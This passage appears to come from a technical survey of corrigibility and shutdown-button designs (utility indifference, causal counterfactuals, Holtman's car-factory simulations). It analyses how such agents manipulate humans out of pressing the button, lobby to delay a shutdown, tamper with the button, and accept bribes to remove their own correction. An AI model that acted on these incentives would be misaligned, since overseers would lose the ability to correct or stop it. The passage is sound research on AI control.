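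Soares answered by splitting the observation into two parts, P and R. P is either "pressed" or "unpressed", and R is everything else the agent observes, including whether the humans seem to be pushing the button. The intervention applies only to P. The agent then treats P as a separate variable that something outside physics controls, and it can reason about a case in which the humans push the button and P is "unpressed" anyway. The value of accepting now depends on which variable triggers the 2 units:

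| | 2 units if the humans don't push | 2 units if P is "unpressed" |
|---|---|---|
| U_N the agent expects under do(unpressed) | −1 | +1 |
| U_N it actually gets, with a press certain | −1 | −1 |
| Decision | refuse | accept |

When the payment depends on whether the humans physically push the button, the agent reasons correctly. Holding P at "unpressed" doesn't change its belief that they will push, so it doesn't expect to receive the 2 units. With a reliable button, P is "unpressed" exactly when the humans don't push, so the two deals always pay out together. Yet the agent values the deal that depends on P 2 units more than the other.

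The press doesn't have to be certain, either. If its probability is 0.9, the deal on P is worth −1 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.8, but the agent still values it at +1, as it would for any other probability. Someone who knows that a press is coming can therefore promise the agent a fortune if there is no press, at no risk, and ask for almost anything in return. The agent doesn't count itself as cheated, because after the press the formula credits it with the +1 it would have had. The designers bear the loss, because they wanted the resources that U_N was supposed to measure.

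Soares conceded that the agent could be exploited in this way. He wrote that the intuitive fix was to stop P from causing anything else in the graph, for example by having the agent act as if the other party couldn't observe P or respond to it. He thought this would be very difficult to set up and "horribly hacky".

The agent's shutdown and the safe halt of the machinery are both effects of the press. If the agent planned as if nothing responded to P, it would have no reason to connect the machines to the button, and the formula would lose its main advantage over the 2015 correction. The designers would therefore have to keep the arrows to the machines and cut the arrow to the person offering the deal. But that person doesn't need access to P. They could instead promise 2 units if the agent is still running tomorrow, which would work as well because under do(unpressed) the agent expects to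 be running tomorrow. To block every such deal, the designers would have to cut the arrows to all the visible consequences of a shutdown.

A reply in the thread looked for a way to recognize these deals instead. They are unusual because they are attractive only because of how the agent calculates its utility. The agent might therefore refuse any deal that exists only because of some property of its own algorithm. The commenter thought this rule was too rigid and wondered about a probabilistic version, but didn't work one out.

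How much this matters depends on how much worse a shutdown-safe agent is allowed to perform. When a commenter on *A shutdown problem proposal* objected that its do-operator design would lose money to anyone who knew that the button and the human's push are correlated, the reply was that corrigible agents should be expected to be inefficient in some ways. Another commenter thought that bad bets already violated the terms of the problem, because the agent isn't supposed to make worse decisions in exchange for safety. The 2015 paper's fifth demand, that the agent otherwise maximize U_N, supports this stricter reading, since an agent that hands over its resources for an empty promise isn't maximizing U_N.

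Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, tried to avoid Pearl's do-operator and suggested defining a counterfactual by conditioning on a chaotic random event that the AI can't influence. *Forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015) gives the example of a question-answering AI with a small chance of producing no output. The rest of the time, it predicts what would have happened if it had stayed silent. Because silence can really happen, it is easier to interpret than a change in P without any movement of the humans' hands.

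For the shutdown button, the random event would be something like the wire failing in Armstrong's original design, so the agent would still take that design's bad bets. In a comment on Armstrong's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano added that conditioning on very unlikely events can lead to strange beliefs, such as sceptical hypotheses. If the wire almost never fails, an agent that takes its failure as given may think it more likely that its whole picture of the world is wrong.

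## Taylor's agent, which cares only about the cases where the button malfunctions

Taylor and Olah's full rule has the agent evaluate its whole plan under do(pressed) and do(unpressed), so the agent has no reason to build the mechanical arm that Soares's formula would make it build. Taylor and Olah (2016) state the rule in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* for any agent that should pursue a goal while ignoring one route by which its actions affect the result, which for a shutdown-safe agent is the button.

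As in the simpler form of the rule, the agent looks for a stable plan, meaning one that is still the best when it holds the chance of a press fixed at p, the real probability under that plan. It now scores plans by:

*(1 − p) × E[U_N | do(unpressed)] + p × E[U_S | do(pressed)]*

The agent therefore knows how likely a press is, but plans as if nothing it does could change that.

Sometimes the only stable plan is a random one. In an example from the comments on the post, the agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent copies the agent's output, and the agent scores 1 if the two outputs differ. If the agent plans to output 0, the opponent will output 0 too, and 1 looks better when the opponent's output is held fixed. A plan to output 1 fails in the same way. Tossing a fair coin is stable, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that a stable plan always exists if the agent may randomize. The rule values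 the coin toss at 0.5, but the agent will actually score 0.

The gap is larger in a ten-step game that Taylor and Olah describe. At each step the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press its button or destroy it. The human presses the button after the eighth paperclip. U_N counts paperclips, and U_S counts the steps that the agent spends shut down. A commenter worked out that the agent should shut down at once with probability 4/9, and otherwise make paperclips until it sees a press. This makes p equal to 5/9, and with p fixed at that value, both options seem to be worth 50/9, or about 5.6. But if the agent shuts down at once, the human never presses the button, and the agent scores 0 because it made no paperclips. If it makes paperclips, the human presses the button after the eighth, and the agent scores 2 for the two steps it then spends shut down. Its true average is 10/9,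 or about 1.1, whereas it would have scored 7 by making seven paperclips and stopping.

The agent also ignores warnings. In another comment's example, a human tosses a fair coin in front of the agent and will press the button if and only if it lands heads. Before the human acts on the result, the agent must make either a paperclip or a staple. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is then pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and anything else is worth nothing. The agent should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, for an average of 2.5. But under do(pressed) and do(unpressed), the coin has no connection with the button, so the agent values this plan at only 1.25. It values always making a paperclip at 1.5, so it does that instead.

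A reply suggested that this was the intended behaviour, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button. The commenter answered that designers want more from a shutdown-safe agent than this rule provides. If the programmers seem about to shut the agent down, it should suspect that its goal is wrong and start shutting down safely, without trying to influence their decision.

One way to change the rule is to calculate p from a separate assumption about how the agent behaves, as Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests. A commenter there points out that the assumption could be badly wrong. If the agent is assumed to act at random, the humans may have no reason to press the button, so the real agent will be confident that they won't and will make no effort to check whether they have. The agent could update p as evidence comes in, but it might then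 prefer to rewrite itself to keep p at its current value. An agent that treats the press as independent of its own behavior has no obvious reason to want its future self to revise p.

### A die inside the button

Taylor got almost the same behaviour from an ordinary utility function, with no do-operator. In Taylor's setup, the button contains a hidden three-sided die. The agent can see whether the button goes down, but it can't see the die or influence the roll.

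| Result of the die | Probability | What the button does | The agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam | ε | Stays up, however hard anyone pushes | q × U_N |
| Trigger | ε | Goes down by itself | (1 − q) × U_S |
| Blank | 1 − 2ε | Goes down if and only if someone pushes it | 0 |

The probability ε is tiny, perhaps one in a million, so the button nearly always works normally. When it does, the agent's utility is always zero, so the agent cares only about the two rare results in which the die overrides the humans.

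To see why this imitates an intervention, start with the agent's expected utility:

*ε × q × E[U_N | jam] + ε × (1 − q) × E[U_S | trigger]*

Both terms contain ε, and dividing every plan's score by the same number doesn't change which plan is best, so ε drops out. The remaining expected values are conditional on the die, which is normally a different thing from intervening. But nothing that affects the humans affects the die. If the humans try to press the button with probability 0.4, they still do so with probability 0.4 given a jam. The only difference is that the button stays up. These are exactly the agent's beliefs under do(unpressed), and the same argument works for a trigger and do(pressed). So the agent picks the plan with the highest value of:

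*q × E[U_N | do(unpressed)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(pressed)]*

Here q is the weight on the unpressed case. If q equals the real probability that the button will stay up, given the agent's plan, the rule becomes Olah and Taylor's, with q in place of 1 − p. If q is close to 1, the agent plans almost entirely for an unpressed button, much like the agent in Armstrong's design with the wire. Taylor sets q to 1/2, and the examples below do the same.

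The die makes do(unpressed) an event that can really happen, rather than a calculation in an altered model. Armstrong's counterfactuals based on chaotic events work the same way, and he also suggests using a past result that someone has recorded but not yet revealed, or a fact about the AI's own decisions that the AI can't access. Soares objected that this would amount to causal decision theory. Armstrong replied that he meant it only for events such as a press, which it would replace with "something more unhackable", and not for the agent's own decisions. *The best value indifference method so far* describes an earlier setup of Armstrong's that works like Taylor's die, with rare quantum events that either push the button down or hold it up.

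The die has to stay hidden from the agent. An agent that learned the result was blank would have a utility of zero whatever it did, so it would have no reason to shut down when told to.

### What the agent does with its button

If the agent sees that the button has stayed up, it can infer that the die was probably blank and the humans probably left the button alone. But that case adds nothing to its utility, and a trigger would have pushed the button down, so the only case left that matters is a jam, and the agent pursues U_N. If it sees the button go down, the only case that matters is a trigger, and it pursues U_S. Either way it does what the designers wanted, even though it is nearly certain that its utility will be zero.

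Before the press, Taylor's agent has no reason to push the button or to stop anyone else from pushing it, because pushing does nothing if the die jams the button and guarding it does nothing if the die triggers it. The trick with the mechanical arm fails for the same reason. Armstrong once wrote that causal counterfactuals would let an agent use its button as an improbability drive. In the comments on Armstrong's *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* (2017), Taylor pointed out that this applies only to the version that conditions on the press, and Armstrong removed the claim.

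The agent also prepares for both cases. Suppose one plan is worth 10 under U_N and nothing under U_S, another is worth the reverse, and the agent can wait to see the button before choosing, which reduces the value by 1. Committing to either plan now is worth 5, and waiting is worth 9. Taylor expects the agent to gather resources and delay important decisions until the button's state is settled. Designers would mostly want an agent that may be about to shut down to delay such decisions. They may be less happy about the resource gathering, because an agent with many resources is harder to stop if the button fails for some other reason.

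A LessWrong contributor named Hobson later reinvented this design without the die. In Hobson's example, an AI with a broomstick has to fill a cauldron. A broken circuit breaker has disabled its stop button, and the AI could mend the breaker first. If it assumed that nobody would press the button, it would have no reason to spend time on the repair. Hobson instead deletes every arrow into the stop button in the AI's causal graph and sets the probability of a press to 50%. The AI will now take a little time to mend the breaker, because its goal is to stop if the button is pressed, and the button's signal has to pass through the breaker.

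Hobson noted that this AI will ignore a human hand moving toward the button, and will switch off only when it sees the button go down. This is partly good, because an AI that ignores the hand won't grab it. But the AI also ignores the hand as evidence that a press is coming. Suppose a crane can put down its load now, which would lower U_N by 8 if no press followed and raise U_S by 5 if one did. With both cases weighted equally, the agent keeps the load in the air. It does the same even when the hand is an inch from the button and the real probability of a press is 99%, although the expected gain from putting the load down would then be nearly 5 and the expected loss only 0.08.

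Hobson's AI has no particular reason to avoid pressing its own button, either. If someone leaves the button on the floor in its path, the AI may step on it by accident. Hobson later marked the design obsolete because the AI makes the wrong side bets about whether somebody will press the button.

### Betting that the humans and the button will disagree

Taylor's agent also makes wrong bets. Suppose a stranger offers to pay it 1 if the button malfunctions, and to take c from it if the button works. The button works if it goes down when the humans try to press it and stays up when they don't. The humans try with probability 0.4, and we assume for now that both U_N and U_S value the money.

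| | Under do(unpressed) | Under do(pressed) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disagreement | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability of agreement | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Value of the bet | 0.4 − 0.6c | 0.6 − 0.4c |

The two values average 0.5 − 0.5c, so the agent accepts whenever c is below 1. In reality, the humans and the button disagree only if the die jams the button when the humans push it or triggers it when they don't, which happens with probability 0.4ε + 0.6ε = ε. If ε is one in a million, the agent will stake 0.9 to win 1 at odds of about a million to one against. The stranger can also raise the stakes by asking for 900,000 and promising a million.

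When q is 1/2, the probability that the humans try to press the button cancels out. The agent would accept the same bet whether the humans were certain to try or certain not to, so learning more about them doesn't protect the agent.

A shut-down agent may have no use for money, in which case only U_N values the payoff. The bet is then worth 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6c), and the agent accepts any c below 2/3. The humans' intentions now affect which bets the agent accepts, but in the wrong direction, because a stranger can take more from it when the humans are more likely to want it shut down. If the probability that they try rises to 0.9, the agent will stake anything up to 9 to win 1.

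The agent can know that it will lose the bet. It accepts because its utility function gives no weight to the cases in which it loses its stake after an ordinary press or an ordinary decision not to press. Taylor puts "believe" in quotation marks when describing the agent's attitude to the button. In the comments on Armstrong's 2015 post, Christiano argues that there is no point in distinguishing an AI with a false belief from one whose values make it plan as if the belief were true, because the two behave identically. The distinction may still matter for other tasks, since an agent with accurate beliefs can report, if asked, that it will lose the bet.

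Like the deal that exploits Soares's formula, this is a pure bet, and the designers bear the loss. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* defines a "sane pure bets" condition, which requires an agent to rank options by their expected normal utility when they make a press equally likely, and proves that this condition conflicts with indifference to the press.

### Preventing resistance

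Yudkowsky pointed out to Taylor that the design can also give the agent a reason to manipulate people, which is a worse fault than losing money to strangers.

The agent runs into trouble because humans will react if they push the button and nothing happens. Taylor suggests that they might try to shut the AI down by other means, such as bombs. In a 2017 post, Armstrong imagines them trying again to change the AI's goal or shut it down, and panicking because something so improbable has happened. These reactions would interfere with the agent's pursuit of U_N, and they occur in precisely the case that the agent plans for when it evaluates do(unpressed).

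Suppose normal operation has a utility of 100 if the humans are content, and 20 if they have tried the button, seen it fail and started to resist. They try it with probability 0.4, so under do(unpressed) the agent expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. If it can manipulate the humans out of resisting and lose only 5 in the process, it expects 95. Manipulation would be worthwhile for any loss below 32. It may also lower U_S, but with equal weights, a loss of 5 there is far too small to outweigh a gain of 27.

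The button almost always works, so hardly any human will be in a position to resist in this way. The agent spends 5 on preventing something that will almost certainly not happen. But it manipulates real people, and does so before anyone knows how the die landed.

The manipulation can also affect whether people press the button. The agent could discourage resistance by persuading people to accept a broken button calmly or, just as well, by persuading them that there is no reason to stop it. Under do(unpressed), people who never reach for the button never discover that it doesn't work, and the agent gets its 100. If the persuasion succeeds, they won't press a working button either. Although the design removes the agent's motive to influence people in order to control the button, it gives the agent another motive to influence the same decision. *Human Control* also has an example in which an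 agent that maximizes a sum of two do(...) terms manipulates its overseer.

U_S can cause a similar problem. Under do(pressed), there is a 0.6 probability that the button goes down when no one wanted it to, and the humans will then probably try to switch the agent back on. If U_S rewards staying off, the agent has a reason to stop them. Armstrong mentions resistance to being switched back on only in passing, and how serious it is depends on how the designers write U_S.

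Taylor thought it would be brittle and unrealistic to rely on telling the humans not to use bombs if the button fails. The agent would have to believe that they would obey, and Christiano, discussing Armstrong's wire, expected that without careful measures people would panic and turn the machine off anyway. He considered it a general weakness of such agents that their behaviour depends heavily on what humans would do in extremely improbable situations. Nobody can observe much of that human behaviour in advance. The order would also be a bad one, because buttons can fail for reasons unrelated to the die, and then people ought to use whatever else they have.

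Designers could also count the bombs as part of the button, so that do(unpressed) holds them back too. The agent would then have no reason to guard against bombs, but it would have to plan for people who had tried both the button and the bombs and were looking for another way to stop it. *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that designers can't list every channel through which someone might stop an AI, and its own method has a related limit because it covers only updates sent through designated channels. The method rewards an agent as if it had refused all of those updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The paper tested this in a grid where two tiles could shut the agent down, only one of which was designated for the purpose, and where the agent could disable either tile by pushing a button.

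The agents were meant to disable the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the designated one. When both tiles were active, the trained agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the maximum of 90%, which was how often the designated tile sent a signal. Blocking undesignated shutdowns makes sense if a thief might use them, but it would also block humans whose official channel has just failed. Designers therefore have to designate any backup channel they want to keep.

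### The correlation that the agent leaves out

Both faults come from the same error in how the agent weighs the possible cases. If ε is negligible, the humans' attempt and the button's state always match. But because the agent gives equal weight to do(unpressed) and do(pressed), and takes the humans' behaviour to be the same under both, it treats the two as independent:

| | Real probability | Weight in the agent's planning |
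|---|---|---|
| Humans try, button down | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Humans don't try, button up | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Humans try, button up | almost 0 | **0.2** |
| Humans don't try, button down | almost 0 | **0.3** |

The agent puts half of the weight on cases that hardly ever happen, so it gives itself an even chance of winning the stranger's bet. Resistance also matters to it for this reason, since cases where humans try and fail make up 0.2 of the 0.5 probability that it gives to an unpressed button. Arbital records a similar suspicion that an agent following Olah and Taylor's rule may misbehave because it gives the actual world a probability at or near zero.

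Thorstad makes a similar complaint about a different shutdown design, in which the agent has no preference between lives of different lengths and aims to do as well as possible for whatever length it gets. He compares it to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off for not having paid. The dodger forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Taylor's agent also considers each case separately, and its designers want it to ignore its own effect on which case comes about, but they don't want it to ignore what the humans' behaviour reveals about the button. They can't easily make it ignore the first without also ignoring the second, because the agent's influence reaches the button through the humans' wish and the hand, and the same arrows in the causal graph make the humans' wish informative about the press.

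A more reliable button doesn't help. The agent's choices don't depend on ε at all, so making malfunctions rarer leaves its plans as they were and moves reality further from them. Take the stranger's bet with c at 0.5, which the agent always values at 0.25:

| ε | Chance that the humans control the button | True value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.485 |
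| One in a million | 0.999998 | about −0.5 |

The agent values the bet correctly only in the top row, where the die always overrides the humans and the button is useless. A reliable button might even increase the agent's motive for manipulation. People who trust a button completely are likely to suspect sabotage and resist harder if it doesn't respond, and the agent will plan for that.

The designers could instead forbid the agent to bet. This would keep it away from the stranger, but it could still lose in the same way without betting against anyone. Suppose the humans always clear the crane's yard before they press the button. At a cost of 1, the agent could install a barrier that would prevent harm worth 10 if it had to shut down while people were still in the yard. Under do(pressed), the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to people being in the yard, because that is the probability that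 nobody was planning to press the button. It therefore installs the barrier, even though the barrier helps only if the button registers a press that the humans didn't make.

The barrier is wasteful but harmless. The manipulation in the last example has the same structure, since the agent loses 5 for certain and gains 80 only if the humans try to press the button and it stays up. A ban that ruled out the manipulation would have to cover every action whose value depends on how the humans' behaviour relates to the button, including most of what an agent would do to prepare for a shutdown.

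Taylor thought it would be better to find a form of indifference that didn't use causal counterfactuals, either directly or by imitating them with a rare event, but was quite unsure whether one existed. Armstrong came to agree that a human pressing the button and a quantum event pressing it "are not really the same". His next method corrects the agent's estimates of what the humans will decide, so that its bets are accurate.

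## Designs that keep accurate beliefs about the press

Two kinds of design try to avoid the bad bets of Taylor's agent by adjusting the agent's goals while keeping its beliefs about the button accurate. Armstrong's next method corrects the agent's estimate of which goal it should have. The other kind, from the 2014 LessWrong discussion, compensates the agent for the change of goal when somebody presses the button.

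### Cancelling the agent's influence on its own goal

Armstrong's method, prior modification, treats the press as information. The agent doesn't know whether it should pursue U_N or U_S, and the humans tell it by leaving the button alone or pressing it. If they will press with probability 0.4, the agent starts with a probability of 0.4 that U_S is the right goal. This rises to 1 if they press and falls to 0 if they don't, so on average it stays at 0.4, as it should when the agent is only learning which goal is right.

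If the agent deceives the humans and the probability of a press drops to 0.1, the estimate for U_S will average 0.1. Armstrong calls an action biased if it shifts the average like this, and the method subtracts the shift. Here the shift is −0.3, so the agent adds 0.3 to its estimate whatever it observes, which gives 0.3 after no press and 1.3 after a press. Since 1.3 isn't a probability, Armstrong takes the closest valid numbers that still average 0.4, which are 1/3 after no press and 1 after a press.

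The deception therefore leaves the agent less sure whether its goal is U_N or U_S. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 under U_N and 0 under U_S, and shutting down is worth 0 under U_N and 10 under U_S. An honest agent always learns its goal and scores 10. A deceptive agent also scores 10 after a press, but otherwise its best option is to carry on, with an expected score of 2/3 × 10, so it averages 7 overall.

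A simpler version of the method keeps the 1.3. After a press, the agent maximizes 1.3 × U_S − 0.3 × U_N. Armstrong points out that this goal is still consistent but gives the agent a reason to make U_N as low as possible.

In Armstrong's main example, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a lottery. It gives U_N and U_S even odds, and arranges for the button to stay up if it wins and go down if it loses. A conditioning agent that gave the two cases equal weight would act as if it had an even chance of winning. Under prior modification, the agent never treats the win as likelier than it is. It pursues U_N if it wins. If it loses, it pursues a mixture of 0.4999995 parts U_N and 0.5000005 parts U_S, which keeps the average over both outcomes at half and half.

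Armstrong concludes that the agent's bets will be accurate. This agent would certainly turn down the stranger's offer to Taylor's agent, a bet that the humans and the button would disagree, because it knows they almost never do.

But the method corrects only the average probability of a press, and an agent can change what decides the press without changing that average. Suppose the humans would press with probability 0.5 for reasons of their own. The agent rewires the button so that the coin from the earlier examples decides instead. Heads, worth 10, leaves the button up, and tails, worth 0, pushes it down. The probability of a press is still 0.5, so the method subtracts nothing. Yet the agent now pursues U_N only when the coin has landed heads, and U_N's contribution to its expected utility rises from 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to 0.5 × 10 = 5. Taylor described this sort of influence in the comments,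 using the example of a robot that flips a coin to decide whether to push the button. Armstrong thought that the method had to deal with bias first, and that correcting for every kind of influence would turn it into a different method, based on what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently.

Taylor also tried to work out what the method would do in a simple shutdown problem, where an agent should switch between making paperclips and shutting down. The method takes the agent's way of estimating its goal as given, and Taylor couldn't tell which estimates to use. Armstrong suggested using the probability of a shutdown command if the agent follows some fixed default policy, and correcting the estimate when the agent departs from that policy. Several actions that each changed this probability a lot should have no effect on average, but he wasn't sure what they would do in an actual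 case.

Armstrong also admits that some manipulation remains. As corrections accumulate, the agent's goal moves further from the one the humans want it to have, as with the 1/3 weight on shutting down. An agent with such a goal usually does better if the humans share it, so it may manipulate their values at the end until they do. He argues that this only undoes, on average, what the agent did to the humans earlier, but the agent will still have manipulated them twice.

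Armstrong and O'Rourke sort indifference methods by what they are for:

- making a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability
- making the agent act as if an event could never happen
- moving the agent from one reward to another, so that until the change it acts as if none were coming

Armstrong's wire makes the agent act as if the signal could never get through. Prior modification and Taylor's die both make the reward depend on an event. Taylor's die is an example of what Armstrong and O'Rourke call causal counterfactuals. The design in their paper most similar to prior modification is the policy counterfactual, which makes the reward depend on whether the event would have happened under a default policy.

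In one example, a robot's job is to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert venue and later serve drinks to anyone wearing one. It gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. The policy counterfactual instead rewards it for serving people who would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot can't change who those people are, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to those it believes to be adults.

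Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this method is no use for giving humans control over the agent in the actual world. If the default policy is to sit still, humans would have had no reason to press the shutdown button under that policy, so an agent that alarms them into pressing it could keep going despite the press.

### Settling up at the moment of the press

To move an agent from one reward to another, Armstrong and O'Rourke pay it a corrective reward when the change happens. The correction in the 2015 paper is a payment of this kind, but the agent calculates it from its first action alone, before it has seen anything. Karl's proposal in the 2014 thread included a formula that also uses what the agent has actually observed:

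*payment = (best U_N the agent could get by carrying on from here) − (best U_S it can get from here)*

"Here" means the situation at the moment of the press, including everything that has happened before it. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus the compensating term. If it shuts down as well as it can, the U_S terms cancel, leaving the U_N it could have obtained by carrying on. Before the press, it therefore plans like a U_N-maximizer that knows a press may come and expects to ignore it.

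Let shutting down be worth s again, and leave aside any presses by humans. The mechanical arm that presses the button on tails now gains the agent nothing:

| | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (probability 0.5) | button up: 10 | button up: 10 |
| Tails (probability 0.5) | button up: 0 | button down: s + (0 − s) = 0 |
| Value | 5 | 5 |

Carrying on after tails would have been worth 0, so the agent gets 0. At the same point, the 2015 correction gave it 10 and Soares's formula gave it 5. If building the arm has any downside, the agent won't build it.

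The agent also values bets on the press correctly. In the deal that exploited Soares's formula, the agent gave up 1 unit of U_N to receive 2 if the button stayed unpressed. With a press probability of 0.9, the agent now values this deal at its true −0.8 and refuses it, because carrying on after a press wouldn't recover the lost unit.

### The car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, worked this idea out for agents that take any number of actions, and tested it in a simulator. The simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. It earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. The button tells it to stop making petrol cars, which cost it 2 each from then on. People in this world are slowly turning against petrol, and will press the button after the sixth step unless the agent lobbies them. At each step the agent has five options:

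- build 10 petrol cars
- build 10 electric cars
- build 9 petrol cars and lobby for an earlier press
- build 9 petrol cars and lobby for a later press
- do nothing

Holtman varied how far one round of lobbying could shift the time of the shutdown button press. The agent knows exactly how its world works, including when the button will be pressed.

Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the press whenever lobbying had any effect, and if the effect was strong enough, the press never happened. For one strength of lobbying, Holtman could stop this by raising the post-press reward for electric cars to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one.

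The 2015 correction failed for a reason that Soares and colleagues hadn't discussed. It requires the agent's expected utility given that nobody presses the button, but this agent is certain that somebody will, so that value is undefined, like a division by zero. Holtman's simulator replaced the undefined value with zero, and the agent kept lobbying.

The agent with the payment built petrol cars for six steps, then switched to electric cars when it saw the press, no matter how effective its lobbying would have been. Petrol cars would have earned 20 per step for the remaining 19 steps, while electric cars earn 10. If we ignore the simulator's discounting of later rewards, the agent therefore receives a payment of 19 × (20 − 10) = 190, and it has no reason to care when the press comes.

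Holtman also simulated the coin and the arm. At the third step, the agent may gamble that step's production. If it wins, it makes 20 cars instead of 10. If it loses, it makes none, and the arm presses the button. The arm costs nothing, and the agent can't gamble without it.

| Chance of winning | No correction | 2015 correction | Payment at the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | declines | gambles | declines |
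| 0.5 | declines | gambles | indifferent |
| 0.6 | declines | gambles | gambles |
| 0.7 | gambles | gambles | gambles |

The gamble breaks even at 0.5, so the agent in the last column judges it only on the odds. The uncorrected agent is too cautious because an early press would cost it the extra income from petrol cars. But at 0.6, the agent with the payment is also willing to arrange for its own button to be pressed, which the 2015 paper's third demand rules out. Holtman addresses this by ensuring that building an arm takes real resources and that the agent can gamble without one.

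Because the agent is indifferent to the press, it will tamper with the button for even the smallest side benefit. Holtman let the agent press or disable the button at the third step, and varied how this affected production during that step. The agent tampered when doing so raised production by 1%, but not when it lowered production by 1%. Holtman therefore recommends designing the button so that tampering takes a lot of effort. For example, the agent could need regular signed messages permitting it to continue, and treat their absence as a press. To disable such a button, it would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

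An outsider can also bribe the agent to remove the correction itself. In another simulation, an outsider offered the agent free petrol cars if it deleted the payment from its reward function. It refused four cars but accepted six, and then began to lobby. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000. Holtman warns that a very large penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to guarding its reward function against remote dangers such as meteorites, and would make it easier to extort.

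### Bob's errand

In 2025 a commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post that reprints parts of MIRI's online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came up with the rule again. In the commenter's example, Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice is also in London, carrying a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. A device compares the travel times to the two places from where he is at that moment and adjusts his pay so that he expects to earn the same as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

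Bob has no reason to steal the transmitter or to keep Alice away from it. If a road ahead of him closes, he can't recover his losses by getting her to press, because the device takes the closure into account. The commenter thinks this design "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching between two goals at any moment, and discovered only afterwards that it was utility indifference with a known tweak against managing the news.

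This has a drawback, which the commenter also describes. Suppose Bob could take a route that is one minute longer but passes close to both places. If Alice is likely to press, whoever wants him at the cathedral would gladly accept the extra minute. Bob won't add even a second to his trip, because the device will make up for any time he loses after a press.

### Planning for a future that won't happen

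Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, calls this "bureaucratic blindness". The paper extends the compensating reward to any new reward function that authorized people upload through a terminal, and proves that the agent always acts as if its current reward function will never change. Holtman compares it to a government agency that keeps granting solar subsidies under the old rules until the new ones take effect, even if its staff know that the old rules are failing. A project team likewise tends to treat its own cancellation as out of scope, so it does not lobby management to continue the project.

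In the factory, the blindness causes waste. At the sixth step, the agent stops production for one step to build a faster petrol line, although it knows that the press will come immediately afterwards and that it will never use the line. The line would increase earnings only in the imagined future where the agent keeps making petrol cars, and the payment credits the agent with those earnings.

The same feature makes the agent accept bad bets again. The agent correctly refused the deal that paid 2 units if nobody pressed the button, but it will accept a deal that pays 2 units if it is still running tomorrow. After a press, its payment is based on what it could earn by carrying on, and if it carried on, it would be running tomorrow and would collect the 2 units. It therefore values the deal at +1, however likely the press is. The agent bets accurately on the press only if the press itself settles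 the bet. If the outcome depends on what the agent does afterwards, the designers can lose as much as they would with Soares's formula.

The blindness also affects what humans have left after the press. In another of Holtman's simulations, the equipment for electric cars will break at step 10 unless the agent maintains it at step 3. The agent skips the maintenance, switches to electric cars after the press, and then stands idle once the equipment fails. It is also indifferent to whether a second petrol line, run by a separate agent, will obey a stop signal, if both versions cost the same to build. Giving it only 90% of the full amount made it choose the line that obeys, but also made it lobby a little.

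Holtman repaired both failures by adding a penalty of 10,000 whenever the factory could no longer reach a minimum level of electric car production. The penalty applies in the imagined future as well as the real one, so it doesn't depend on when the press comes and creates no motive to lobby. But the designers must know in advance which abilities they will want. An agent that protects its electric car line may still let the factory become useless for everything else, so Holtman suggests adding penalties that cover a wide range of possible future goals.

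Betting on the press can give an agent a stake in it, even when the agent's beliefs are accurate. Suppose Bob thinks that Alice will press with probability 0.4, and a passer-by offers to pay him £10 if she doesn't press in return for £5 from him if she does. The bet has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = £4, so he is right to take it. But once he has, he is £15 better off if she doesn't press than if she does, so each percentage point he can take off the probability of a press is worth 15p to him. The device won't reimburse him for a lost bet. If it did, he would have no stake in the press, but he would also take such bets at any odds. A later proof shows that this conflict between having no stake in the press and betting sensibly is general.

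### The people in the imagined future

The payment is calculated as if the agent carries on after someone has just told it to stop. The people in that situation may resist. The agent therefore plans for the same resistance as Taylor's agent does under do(unpressed), and has the same motive to manipulate the humans out of wanting to press the button, even though its beliefs about the button are now correct.

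Holtman found this motive in a second version of the factory. If the agent still builds petrol cars for three steps after the humans have told it to stop, they conclude that something is broken and attack the factory, destroying the petrol equipment. The real agent obeys, so the humans never attack, but the imagined agent disobeys, and they attack it sooner if they change its goal sooner. At intermediate lobbying strengths, the real agent lobbied the humans to delay the change.

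When lobbying was very effective, the motive disappeared again. Holtman finds it encouraging that the design gets more robust as the agent gets more powerful, but the reason is less encouraging. A powerful agent doesn't mind an early change of goal because, in the imagined future, it can talk the humans out of attacking. This depends on persuasion working equally well on people who are deciding whether to change its goal and on people who have just watched it disobey them.

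A reader raised the same worry in the comments on *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, the LessWrong post that announced the paper. The reader argued that an agent that imagines using the terminal does nothing will also imagine people trying to repair the terminal, so it has an incentive to avoid situations in which they use it. Holtman agreed that this was the leftover motive from the second factory, and added that it would affect even an agent with nothing left to learn. Bob avoids this motive only because his device counts travel times and ignores what Alice would do if he kept walking towards the bridge.

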